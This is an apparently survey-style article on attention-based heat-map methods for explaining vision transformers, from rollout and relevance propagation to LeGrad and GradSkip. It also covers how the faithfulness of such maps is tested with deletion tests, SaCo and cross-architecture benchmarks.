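The evidence that lengths add useful information comes from text models. Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to guess which German word each English word translates. Guesses based on the lengths matched human alignments better than guesses based on the weights. In BERT, rare words had longer transformed vectors than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), while the weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). BERT thus collects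 less information from common words, which a map of its weights would not show.

These maps use the values, but their original form leaves out the feed-forward layers. They are also not class-specific, because a vector's length does not depend on its direction. A patch that raises the score for "cat" looks as important as one that lowers it by the same amount, and two patches whose vectors cancel out also look equally important.

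### Relevance and gradients for a chosen class

To make a map depend on a class, one has to start from that class's score and work backwards. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, did this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from before transformers that divides a score among the inputs of each layer in turn. They give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0. In a linear layer, each output i then passes its relevance to the inputs j in proportion to what they added to it:

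$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_k z^+_{ik}}\, R_i$$

Here z_ij is input j's contribution to output i, calculated as the input times its weight, and the plus sign sets negative contributions to zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

Splitting relevance in proportion to each input's contribution works poorly in transformers because they add and multiply vectors that both depend on the image. Suppose a skip connection adds 101 and −100 to get 1. If the output has a relevance of 1, a proportional split assigns 101 to one branch and −100 to the other, and over many layers such numbers grow extremely large. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance of the two branches according to its absolute size, which here gives about 0.502 and 0.498. A similar rescaling restores conservation of total relevance where attention weights multiply values.

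Each attention weight now has a relevance R and also a gradient, which is the rate at which the class score y_c rises when that weight increases and all other weights stay the same. The method multiplies the two, sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and combines the B blocks much as rollout does:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \frac1H\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{(b,h)} \odot R^{(b,h)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}$$

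The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the class token's row of C is the heat map. Chefer and colleagues object that rollout adds up evidence for and against a class as if both supported it. Removing negative entries addresses this objection.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) requires special code for every type of layer and access to the model's internals. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanation methods, lists these requirements as the method's main limitations.

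Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, removed the need for that code by putting the attention weight itself in the place of its relevance:

$$\bar A = \frac1H\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{(h)} \odot A^{(h)}\big)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it in turn. Benchmarks list this version as GAE, GenAtt or CheferCAM. It also works for models that link an image to text or a set of detected objects.

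Neither formula contains the values, but both use them through the gradient. A head's output is a sum of attention weights times transformed value vectors, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial\, \mathrm{head}_i}\cdot W_O W_V x_j$$

Multiplying the attention weight by the transformed value of patch j, measured along the direction that raises the class score, gives an estimate of what the patch contributes to that score through token i. The estimate is exact only if the rest of the network responds linearly.

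In both versions, the feed-forward layers affect the gradients that reach each attention layer, and in the 2020 version they also affect the relevance that reaches it. But the final product contains only attention terms and the identity, so it does not track how a feed-forward layer changed the mixture of information inside a token.

The class-discriminative attention map (CDAM) of Brocki and colleagues is confined to the last block and the classifier. It multiplies each component of the normalised token T_i that enters the last attention layer by its gradient, and adds up the products:

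$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

Here f_c is the score of class c. A token affects this score through its value and through its key, which helps set its attention weight, and the gradient includes both effects. The gradient also passes through the feed-forward layer of the last block. The token scores keep their sign, so the map can show evidence against a class. One variant averages 50 maps made with slightly noisy tokens, and another averages the gradients along a path from zero to the actual tokens.

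CDAM doesn't need a trained class. For example, one can average the final class-token vectors of about ten dog pictures and use a new image's similarity to that average in place of f_c. The map then shows which tokens make the new image similar to the examples.

### Relevance through every layer

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, returned to relevance propagation and carried it through to the input, without a rollout at the end. The main difficulty is again the product of attention weights and values. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor. For an output O = AV, the weight A_ij receives

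$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}}\,R(O_{ip})$$

with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The other half goes to the values. The relevance of the weights continues through the softmax to the queries and keys, so the map also takes account of why a head attended to a patch. The equal split is a convention, however, and a different one would produce a different map.

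LRP can also pass relevance back through the feed-forward layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the usual rule for an activation function such as the GELU, which passes the relevance of a neuron's output unchanged to its input. According to the same paper, early versions of LRP for transformers left the feed-forward blocks out. When they are included, the backward pass assigns a relevance to every neuron at every patch. According to the abstract of *AttnLRP*, the method takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass.

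AttnLRP is class-specific and uses both the values and the feed-forward layers. *Revisiting LRP* argues that relevance methods for transformers still omit the position embeddings. Part of the relevance belongs to a patch's position, so a method that counts only the patch's content loses this part, and the total relevance is no longer conserved.

### Counting how tokens change

TokenTM, from Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, combines gradients with a direct measure of what a layer does to each token. For a token E_j and its transformed version Ẽ_j, the measure multiplies the ratio of their lengths by a term for the similarity of their directions:

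$$w_j = \frac{\lVert \tilde E_j\rVert}{\lVert E_j\rVert}\cdot \frac{\exp(\cos(E_j,\tilde E_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(E_k,\tilde E_k))}$$

With these weights on the diagonal of a matrix W, an attention layer and a feed-forward layer have the update matrices

$$U_{\mathrm{attention}} = I + \frac1H\sum_h (\nabla A^{(h)})^+ \odot (A^{(h)}W^{(h)}), \qquad U_{\mathrm{feed\text{-}forward}} = I + W$$

The map starts from the lengths of the input tokens, and each layer multiplies the map by its own update matrix. The gradient of the class probability makes the result specific to that class.

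TokenTM represents each feed-forward layer's effect with only one number per token. If a token contains information from a bird and from the sky, TokenTM can scale both up or down together, but it cannot represent the layer keeping one and suppressing the other. The scaling is also small, because the direction terms of all tokens sum to 1 and so average about 0.005 with 197 tokens. If a feed-forward layer's output vector is as long as its input vector, a typical token's entry changes by about half a percent.

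The measure of direction is also open to question, because it gives a transformation a higher score for leaving a token's direction unchanged, whether or not that direction matters for the class. When Wu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, most of the improvement came from combining the layers, which raised overlap with object masks from 33.4% to 58.3%. Adding length and direction raised it to 60.3%.

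### Gradients without the weights

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, dropped the attention weight from the product and kept only the gradient. After each block l, LeGrad averages all tokens and applies the model's final classifier, or the text vector of a prompt in the case of CLIP, to get a score s^l for the chosen class. It then averages the positive gradients over heads and over all n + 1 reading tokens:

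$$E^l_j = \frac{1}{H(n+1)}\sum_h\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^{(l,h)}_{ij}}\right)^{+}$$

LeGrad averages these scores over all layers to produce the heat map. It does not multiply matrices across layers, so small numbers cannot shrink further. For models such as SigLIP, which collect patch information with a separate attention layer at the end, LeGrad uses the gradients of that layer instead.

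The earlier example of a three-patch head shows how much the choice of formula matters. The gradient for each patch is the component of its transformed value along the class direction.

| Patch | Raw weight | Weight × gradient | Gradient alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.067 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.49 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.09 | 1 |

Both gradient methods rank patch 2 first. But LeGrad gives patch 3 half the value it gives patch 2, although patch 3 contributes less than a fifth as much. The gradient measures how the score would change if the head attended more to a patch, so a patch can be bright in the heat map even if the head hardly attends to it. This is reasonable to measure, but it differs from what the patch contributed to this prediction.

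LeGrad is class-specific, and its gradient depends on the value vectors. For each block, the gradient also takes into account that block's feed-forward layer, which lies between the attention weights and the score, but not the feed-forward layers of later blocks. The method relies on the final classifier giving meaningful scores for tokens from earlier layers, which the model's training does not ensure.

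A class-specific map can highlight parts of an image even when the model does not assign the image to that class. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) used LeGrad and a method by Chefer and colleagues to make "school bus" maps of a school bus and an ambulance. On a common brightness scale, the ambulance was dimmer, but parts of it still stood out. The maps did not show which combination of parts the model needs to classify an image as a school bus. AtomEx therefore adds a rule that learns groups of similar tokens, such as wheels or rows of windows, and gives each group points if it covers enough of the image. In their example, the bus scored 14 points and the ambulance 2, with 5 needed. The rule predicts the model's decisions well on the images tested, but Tredowicz and colleagues do not claim that it describes how the model reaches them.

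### Filtering and reweighting heads and layers

Several recent proposals keep the formulas above but change which heads or layers they use. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found in *SkipPLUS* that rollout can multiply so many small numbers that the result is close to zero. For this reason, one method from language research produced almost completely black maps on a ViT-Base. Another method, which does not multiply the layers this way, produced noisy maps when it started from the first layers.

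Their remedy, PLUS, applies an explanation method to the part of the network from layer l onwards, repeats this for every l, and adds up the maps. SkipPLUS leaves out the first half of the layers:

$$\mathrm{SkipPLUS} = \sum_{l=m}^{L-1} \mathcal{A}(f_l)(x_l), \qquad m = \lceil L/2\rceil$$

Here 𝒜 is any explanation method, f_l is the network from layer l on, and x_l are its input tokens. With 12 layers, the sum covers the last six. 𝒜 determines whether the result is class-specific and whether it uses the values and feed-forward layers.

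SkipPLUS's cleaner maps may mislead about which pixels mattered, even if they accurately show which tokens the later layers used. The method scores tokens halfway through the network and draws each score at the position of the token's original patch. By then, attention has mixed information from other patches into the token.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, filter heads statistically. They run a separate rollout for each head number, multiplying the attention matrices of head 1 across all layers, then those of head 2, and so on. In each product, they set entries more than K standard deviations above the mean to 1 and the rest to 0. The final map is the sum of the filtered maps, each weighted by its largest value before filtering. This removes faint background, but the map is the same for every class and leaves out the value vectors and feed-forward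 layers. A second version first multiplies the attention weights by class gradients.

The numbering of heads is arbitrary, which is a problem for this method. Head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next, because each layer adds the outputs of all its heads together. Renumbering the heads in a layer would therefore change the heat map without changing any prediction.

Other methods use gradients to weight attention heads. *GMAR* (2025) does this before a rollout. *FocusViT* (2026) combines attention with class-specific gradients, weights each head separately, and skips layers according to how faithful the resulting maps are on validation images. This layer selection addresses the noise in early layers without a fixed rule such as using only the last half. But choosing layers by a faithfulness score gives *FocusViT* an advantage when researchers compare it with other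 methods on a similar score.

GradSkip, from Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, reweights both heads and layers. A head counts for more if its attention goes to tokens with large gradients, or if it concentrates on few tokens. GradSkip also replaces rollout's fixed half with a share that depends on the image. If O^l is the output of block l, the share of relevance that goes through attention is

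$$\beta^l = \frac{\sum \lvert \nabla O^l \cdot O^l\rvert}{\sum \lvert \nabla O^l\cdot O^l\rvert + \sum\lvert \nabla O^l\cdot O^{l-1}\rvert}$$

where the sums run over all tokens and their components. The remainder goes straight down the residual stream. Buratti and colleagues describe O^l as the output of the whole block, which already includes the stream. On that reading, a block that changed nothing would have O^l equal to O^{l−1} and still send half of the relevance through attention, so the formula only partly fixes the problem. GradSkip is class-specific through its gradients, and it uses the lengths of the tokens rather than their values.

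### Adding the feed-forward layers to an attention map

The table compares what the main methods include. All of them depend indirectly on the feed-forward layers, because queries and keys come from a residual stream that those layers have changed. The last column shows whether a method also accounts for how the feed-forward layers change the information that attention has moved.

| Method | Specific to a class | Uses the values | Counts the feed-forward layers |
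|---|---|---|---|
| Raw last-layer map | No | No | No |
| Attention rollout | No | No | No |
| Norm-based map | No | Yes, their length | No |
| Chefer and colleagues, both versions | Yes | Yes | Only in the backward signal |
| CDAM | Yes | Yes, in the last block | Only in the last block |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TokenTM | Yes | Yes, length and direction | As one factor per token |
| LeGrad | Yes | Yes, through the gradient | Only within each block |
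| Statistical filtering | Only with gradients | Only with gradients | Only in the backward signal, with gradients |
| FocusViT | Yes | Yes, through the gradient | Only in the backward signal |
| GradSkip | Yes | No, token lengths instead | Only in the backward signal |

A feed-forward layer cannot move information between tokens, but it can change which source tokens contribute most to a token's vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, extended the norm-based map to measure this change. After the attention layer, each token's vector is a sum of vectors, one from each source token. The first matrix of the feed-forward layer is linear, so the input s of each neuron is also a sum of shares s_j, one from each source token. The neuron's output cannot be split in the same way, because its non-linearity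 g does not preserve sums: g(s_1 + s_2) is generally not equal to g(s_1) + g(s_2).

To divide the neuron's activation among the sources, they use integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from zero to the actual input. Leaving out bias terms, the integral has a simple solution:

$$h_j = s_j\int_0^1 g'(\alpha s)\,d\alpha = s_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}$$

Each source's contribution to a neuron's input is multiplied by the same factor. For the GELU, this factor is close to 1 when the neuron is strongly active and close to 0 when its input is strongly negative, so almost nothing from the sources passes through an inactive neuron.

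Suppose source A sends 3 to one neuron and 1 to another, while source B sends −1 and −4 to the same two neurons. As vectors, A's contribution has length 3.2 and B's has length 4.1, so B looks more important. The first neuron receives 2 in total and passes on 98% of each source's contribution. The second receives −3 in total and passes on about 0.1%. The contributions that are passed on have lengths of about 2.9 for A and 1.0 for B, so A now looks more important.

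The second matrix of the feed-forward layer then maps these shares back to the residual stream. Adding the skip connection and the normalisation, which Kobayashi and colleagues had already decomposed, gives an attention map for the entire layer. This map still uses vector lengths and is not specific to any class.

The tests covered only language models: eleven versions of BERT and RoBERTa, GPT-2, and a similar model called OPT. A component's effect on the map was measured as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after it. For the feed-forward network, this effect averaged 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, and was larger in certain layers. The network tended to strengthen links between parts of a word, or between words that form a fixed expression. The skip connections and normalisation around it partly cancelled these effects.

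The method should also work for images, since GPT-2 and the ViT both normalise tokens before each layer and use the same kind of feed-forward network. But image patches have no obvious equivalent of word parts or fixed expressions, so the text results do not show how strongly a vision transformer's neurons would reorder its patches.

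## Whether the heat maps are faithful to the model

Two methods can give their top scores to different patches for the same image and prediction. Choosing between them requires a test of faithfulness, which compares a map's scores with what the model's output depends on. People often judge heat maps by other properties that are easier to check. A map is plausible if it looks right to a person, it localises well if its high scores fall on the labelled object, and it is stable if small changes to the image barely change the map.

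A map can have any of these properties without being faithful. Suppose a model recognises a class by a watermark in the corner of the photographs. A faithful map would highlight the watermark, so it would miss the object and look wrong to a person. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) found ImageNet classes in which several models relied heavily on watermarks or background artefacts.

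Attention rollout can produce stable maps while doing poorly on two other measures. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on a ViT-B/16. Rollout's maps changed least when the image changed slightly, but they were nearly flat and so had little that could change. Rollout's brightest pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point, and it scored lowest of the 13 methods on one of the two faithfulness measures.

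### The debate over attention as explanation

The best-known argument against reading attention weights as explanations comes from language research. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that read a text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the words in both directions. A single attention layer then averages the resulting vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. Jain and Wallace set out two conditions that must hold if attention weights explain a prediction, and tested whether either does.

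One test of faithfulness assumes that attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the change in output when they left out one word. They measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The τ between attention and gradients averaged less than 0.5 on every dataset and about 0.1 on one. The other two measures generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. In simpler models that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the τ between attention and gradients was much higher, mostly between 0.65 and 0.8.

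The other premise is that different attention weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times and found that the output often barely changed. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 on the classification tasks. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste". Moving the weight to "was" gave the same prediction, though the two words cannot both be mainly responsible for it. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as medical notes of diabetic patients, where a few words were decisive.

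Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but objected to the second experiment on two grounds. First, a model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest, whereas Jain and Wallace set them by hand for one text at a time and did not show that a single model could produce all those alternative weights. Second, the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that the strength of this second objection depends on what the explanation is for, since several explanations can coexist if they only have to be plausible. They agree that when an explanation has to be faithful, it matters whether other weights would work equally well, but they argue that testing this requires a trained model.

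Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to imitate the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. On four datasets, the new models were about as accurate as the originals, and their weights differed by more than 0.4 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69. But the alternative weights were less useful than the originals when fixed in a simple network that saw each word without its context, as measured by the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

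| Weights given to the simple network | Film reviews (IMDb) | Diabetes notes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| From the original attention model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the weights are faithful, because a second network's success with them does not establish how the first network used them. The two papers take fairly similar positions on faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation of a prediction.

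### Which premises carry over to vision transformers

Jain and Wallace suspected that the poor agreement came from the recurrent network, because each word's vector may contain information from all the other words, while the heat map shows that vector's weight at the original word. Late patch tokens in a ViT have the same problem. A raw map also leaves out the values, which gradients depend on, so there is no reason to expect the map and the gradients to agree closely.

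Different attention weights can also produce the same output in a ViT, and one can prove this for a single head. In ViT-B/16, the class token's weights in one head combine 197 value vectors of length 64. Keeping the result fixed imposes 64 equations on the weights, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds one more. The 197 weights can therefore change in at least 132 independent directions without changing the head's output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues that, because of this freedom, one cannot explain a prediction by claiming that it would have been different under different attention weights.

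Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to vision transformers. A head cannot set its 197 weights independently. With the keys fixed, it can produce only the weights that some query of length 64 gives, which excludes almost all of the alternatives. They also note that alternative weights are especially easy to find for a model that outputs a single number, as most of the text classifiers did. An ImageNet model outputs 1,000 scores, which makes alternatives harder to find.

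The experiment's design transfers least well to ViTs. The text models had one attention layer just before the output, whereas ViT-Base has 144 heads, and a later head can make up for a change in an earlier one. If altering one head leaves the prediction unchanged, that is therefore weak evidence about attention as a whole. A ViT clearly needs attention, since blocking attention between patches removed nearly all class information from the patch tokens. But the exact weights in the last layer may matter little if many patch tokens contain the same class information by then.

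*AnswerMap* (2026) provides some direct evidence from a model that answers questions about images. It greys out the eighth of the image that an explanation scores highest and counts how many of the model's correct answers change. On questions about text in photographs, 18.8% changed with attention maps and 8.2% with random regions. On questions about objects and their relations, 3.0% changed with attention maps and 4.5% with random regions, so attention did no better than chance. The attention weights came from the language part of the model, so the result does not apply directly to class-token maps.

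### Deletion and insertion tests

Most faithfulness tests for images follow the same idea as leaving out words. In a deletion test, the researcher

1. ranks the patches by their score in the heat map,
2. removes the highest-scoring patches, for example the top 5%,
3. runs the model again and records its confidence in the chosen class,
4. repeats this with more patches until none are left, and
5. computes the area under the curve of confidence against the share removed.

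If a map is faithful, deleting the highest-scoring patches first should make confidence fall early, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. If confidence starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as each quarter of the image is deleted, the area is 0.25. If it falls more slowly, to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.55. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scoring patches first, so a larger area is better. Deleting the lowest-scoring patches first is another option, and it should leave the prediction intact for as long as possible.

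*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) scores each method by taking the area for deleting the least important patches first and subtracting the area for deleting the most important first. On ImageNet, the score was 0.27 for attention rollout, 0.34 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.38 for the paper's own gradient-based method. On a two-class set of photographs from the VOC collection, rollout fell to 0.15, while the other two rose to 0.40 and 0.46. A likely reason is that rollout produces the same map for every class.

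The main weakness of these tests is that "removing" a patch usually means painting it grey or black. Ordinary photographs don't contain dozens of black squares, so the squares themselves may lower the confidence of a model trained on such photographs. Kang and colleagues call this missingness bias. A map could then get a low deletion score because its squares happen to disrupt the model most.

ViTs offer a way around this, because they can process sequences of any length. Kang and colleagues leave a patch token out of the sequence altogether and measure its influence as

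$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

where ŷ is the confidence in the correct class with all patches and ŷ₋ₖ the confidence without patch k. They argue that the shortened input remains natural for the model. This is convincing for one missing patch out of 196, but less so for a hundred, unless the model learned from incomplete images, as masked autoencoders do.

Removing patches one at a time also misses evidence that occurs twice. If either of two wheels is enough for the model to recognise a bus, removing one changes nothing, so both wheels appear unimportant. Deletion tests that remove patches cumulatively can detect this, but they give the model stranger inputs.

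### SaCo and the random-map problem

A deletion test uses only the order of the scores, so a map that gives one patch 90% of the total score can get the same result as a map that gives it slightly more than its neighbours. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), which also checks whether large differences in score correspond to differences in effect on the prediction.

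SaCo sorts the pixels by score and divides them into K groups of equal size, usually ten. It replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour, puts it back before moving on to the next, and records how far the model's confidence falls. Then it compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score has at least as large an effect, SaCo adds the difference between their scores to a running sum, and otherwise it subtracts the difference:

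$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,\big(s(G_i)-s(G_j)\big)}{\sum_{i<j}\big|s(G_i)-s(G_j)\big|}$$

Here s(G_i) is the total score of group i. For example, three groups might have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them might lower confidence by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. The first group has the highest score and the largest effect, so its score differences from the other two, 3 and 5, are added. The last two groups are in the wrong order, so the difference between their scores, 2, is subtracted. Dividing the result, 6, by the sum of the three differences, 10, gives 0.6. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1, while a random map should average about 0.

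Wu and colleagues applied SaCo and four common deletion measures to ten explanation methods and to maps of random numbers, using three ViTs and three image datasets. On the common measures, the random maps did about as well as advanced methods and sometimes outscored them, including the relevance method that Chefer and colleagues published in 2020. In one example, removing the top 30% of the pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the scores came from that relevance method, raw attention or a random map. The deletion measures also gave conflicting rankings. Integrated gradients ranked best when the most important pixels were removed first, but worst when the least important pixels were removed first.

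Some of the random maps' success may come from how they spread out the deleted pixels. Each pixel gets its own random number, so deleting the top 10% removes about 26 of the 256 pixels in every patch. An attention map scores whole patches, so deleting its top 10% leaves most patches intact. Deleting scattered pixels across the entire image may harm a model's predictions more than deleting a few whole patches, whatever those patches contain. A fairer random baseline would shuffle the scores of whole patches.

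With SaCo, Wu and colleagues could also test which ingredients make an attention map more faithful. These are the averages for the three models on ImageNet with ten groups:

| Attention used | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers combined | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Both additions help, and gradients help more, which makes sense because they bring in the values and the chosen class. But even the best method scores far below 1, and the scores depend on the number of groups. The best method got 0.60 with five groups and 0.37 with twenty. SaCo also has weaknesses. It still replaces pixels with a flat colour, though only a tenth of them at a time, and it can miss evidence that occurs in two groups because it restores each group before removing the next.

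### A benchmark across architectures

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues measured several properties of the same maps across eight networks: a ViT-B/16, a convolutional network and six newer designs that change or replace the standard attention layer. The maps explained each network's own predictions on the same 1,000 ImageNet images with object masks. The benchmark applied rollout and AttnLRP (the relevance method that runs through every layer) only to the ViT-B/16, because both methods need standard attention.

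The table shows five of the 13 methods on that model. RISE and occlusion use only the model's inputs and outputs. RISE averages over many random masks, and occlusion slides a blank square across the image. Grad-CAM, which was developed for convolutional networks, weights a late layer's features by their gradients. The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between a map's scores and the change in output when pixels are removed. Lower instability is better.

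| Method | Faithfulness estimate | Brightest pixel in object's box | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.089 | 73% | 0.19 |
| Occlusion | 0.079 | 76% | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 93% | 1.94 |
| AttnLRP | −0.025 | 83% | 0.93 |
| Attention rollout | −0.120 | 64% | 0.09 |

Grad-CAM found the object most often but had almost no measurable faithfulness. Its localisation was also less impressive than it looks, because the boxes are large and usually central. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of a map's total score that fell inside the exact outline of the object. For Grad-CAM on this model it was 56%, compared with 18% for a uniform map. No method they tested this way exceeded 60% on any network.

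RISE and occlusion had the highest faithfulness estimates, but they compute their scores by masking the image, which gives them an advantage because the test does the same. The benchmark also took the absolute value of every score. For a signed method such as AttnLRP, this makes evidence against the class look important, which may partly explain AttnLRP's low value.

The benchmark's second faithfulness measure, faithfulness correlation, showed no significant difference between methods (p = 0.57). It removes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the total score of each set. Across all methods and networks, the averages lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while results for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, which may be too few to affect the prediction. *HiLRP* (2026), a separate benchmark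 of 14 methods on ten networks, also found this measure indistinguishable from noise, and it found no earlier method reliable on all types of ViT.

A method's rank on one network only weakly predicted its rank on another. For localisation, the average rank correlation between networks was 0.35. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot choose a method for ViTs by its record on convolutional networks. But the eight networks also differ in size, so architecture may not be the only cause of the changes in rank.

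### How the removal method changes the result

Mistaking a plausible heat map for a faithful one could do the most harm in medical imaging. A map that highlights a tumour may persuade a doctor that the model has recognised it, even if the prediction rests on something else. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) studies a model that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or without lesion. The model processes each scan slice by slice with a DINOv3 vision transformer and combines the slices with a second transformer.

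They ran the same deletion test with four ways of removing patches. Three replaced the patches with a fixed brightness. The fourth, attention masking, blocked them inside the attention computation, so no information from them could reach the rest of the model. The table gives the area under the confidence curve on 116 test scans; lower is better. Gradient rollout is attention rollout with gradients added.

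| Method | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method was only 0.009 better than a random ranking, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods were 0.176 better than random. The black value lay outside the range of any test scan, and the black-patch scores are all close to one third, the expected average over three classes if the output is unrelated to the scan. The black patches seem to have disabled the model almost at once, regardless of where they were. This suggests that the random-map problem comes partly from how the common tests remove pixels, and that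 researchers can reduce it without giving up deletion tests.

Poolpol and colleagues also tested how much of the gradient methods' advantage comes from knowing the class by averaging each method's maps over all three classes, which removes that information. Gradient rollout's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as raw last-layer attention (0.407) and ordinary rollout (0.413). Most of its advantage therefore came from knowing the class. The gains from gradients in the SaCo study may have the same source, since those gradients are also class-specific.

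The maps' appearance was a poor guide to their scores. In a malignant case, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, though their average deletion scores differed widely. In a scan without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient rollout produced visibly different maps despite almost equal average scores. The model was right on only 57% of the scans, and the study covers one model and one task, so the study's ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. The removal method also affected the results, so the findings of any study that uses only one may depend on that choice.

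### Small perturbations and Faithful ViTs

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, raised a different problem: slight changes to an image can move the focus of a ViT's attention and so change the explanation. They call a model a Faithful ViT if, for every image x′ within a distance R of the original x,

$$\frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')|}{k}\ \ge\ \beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad D\big(\bar y(x'),\bar y(x)\big)\ \le\ \gamma$$

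Here T_k is the set of the k highest-scoring positions in the attention vector, ȳ is the model's distribution over classes, and D measures how much two distributions differ. The top patches and the prediction must both stay mostly the same. The proposed fix, denoised diffusion smoothing, adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images), and gives the cleaned image to the ViT.

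Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiments. They attacked each image by changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, then measured how well the heat maps separated objects from background. The table gives the share of pixels correctly assigned to object or background.

| Heat map under attack | ViT | ViT with smoothing | DeiT | DeiT with smoothing |
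|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Attention rollout | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Smoothing helped in most cases, but it made raw attention worse on DeiT. It also multiplied the running time, sometimes by more than ten, and Kurek and colleagues reject the original claim that the method is efficient. They found a counterexample to one theorem as published, could not verify another, and proved corrected versions of both. The damage from the attack was moderate even before smoothing. Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.73 here under attack, compared with the 0.80 they had reported on unaltered images.

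Kurek and colleagues also rightly object that the definition describes robustness, and they would call the result a robust ViT. A map that highlighted the same central patches in every image would meet the condition on the top patches. Conversely, if an attack makes the model rely on different patches, a faithful map has to change. The experiment in the table doesn't measure faithfulness either, since it compares the maps with object masks. With smoothing, the map explains a new system that includes the diffusion model, so it isn't evidence about how the original ViT treated the original image.

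### What a map can be used for

An untested attention map shows where the attention weights of one or more heads are concentrated. It can help find things to investigate, such as a bright corner that turns out to contain a hospital's label. If a method has been shown to localise well, its maps can also serve as rough object outlines, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

To claim that a model tends to use certain regions, a researcher needs a heat-map method that has beaten a random ranking of patches on the same type of model and similar images, preferably with more than one way of removing patches. The maps should also be specific to the class in question. The researcher can then use them to estimate, for example, how often a classifier relies on the background. Because such tests average over many images, individual maps can still be wrong even when the method does well.

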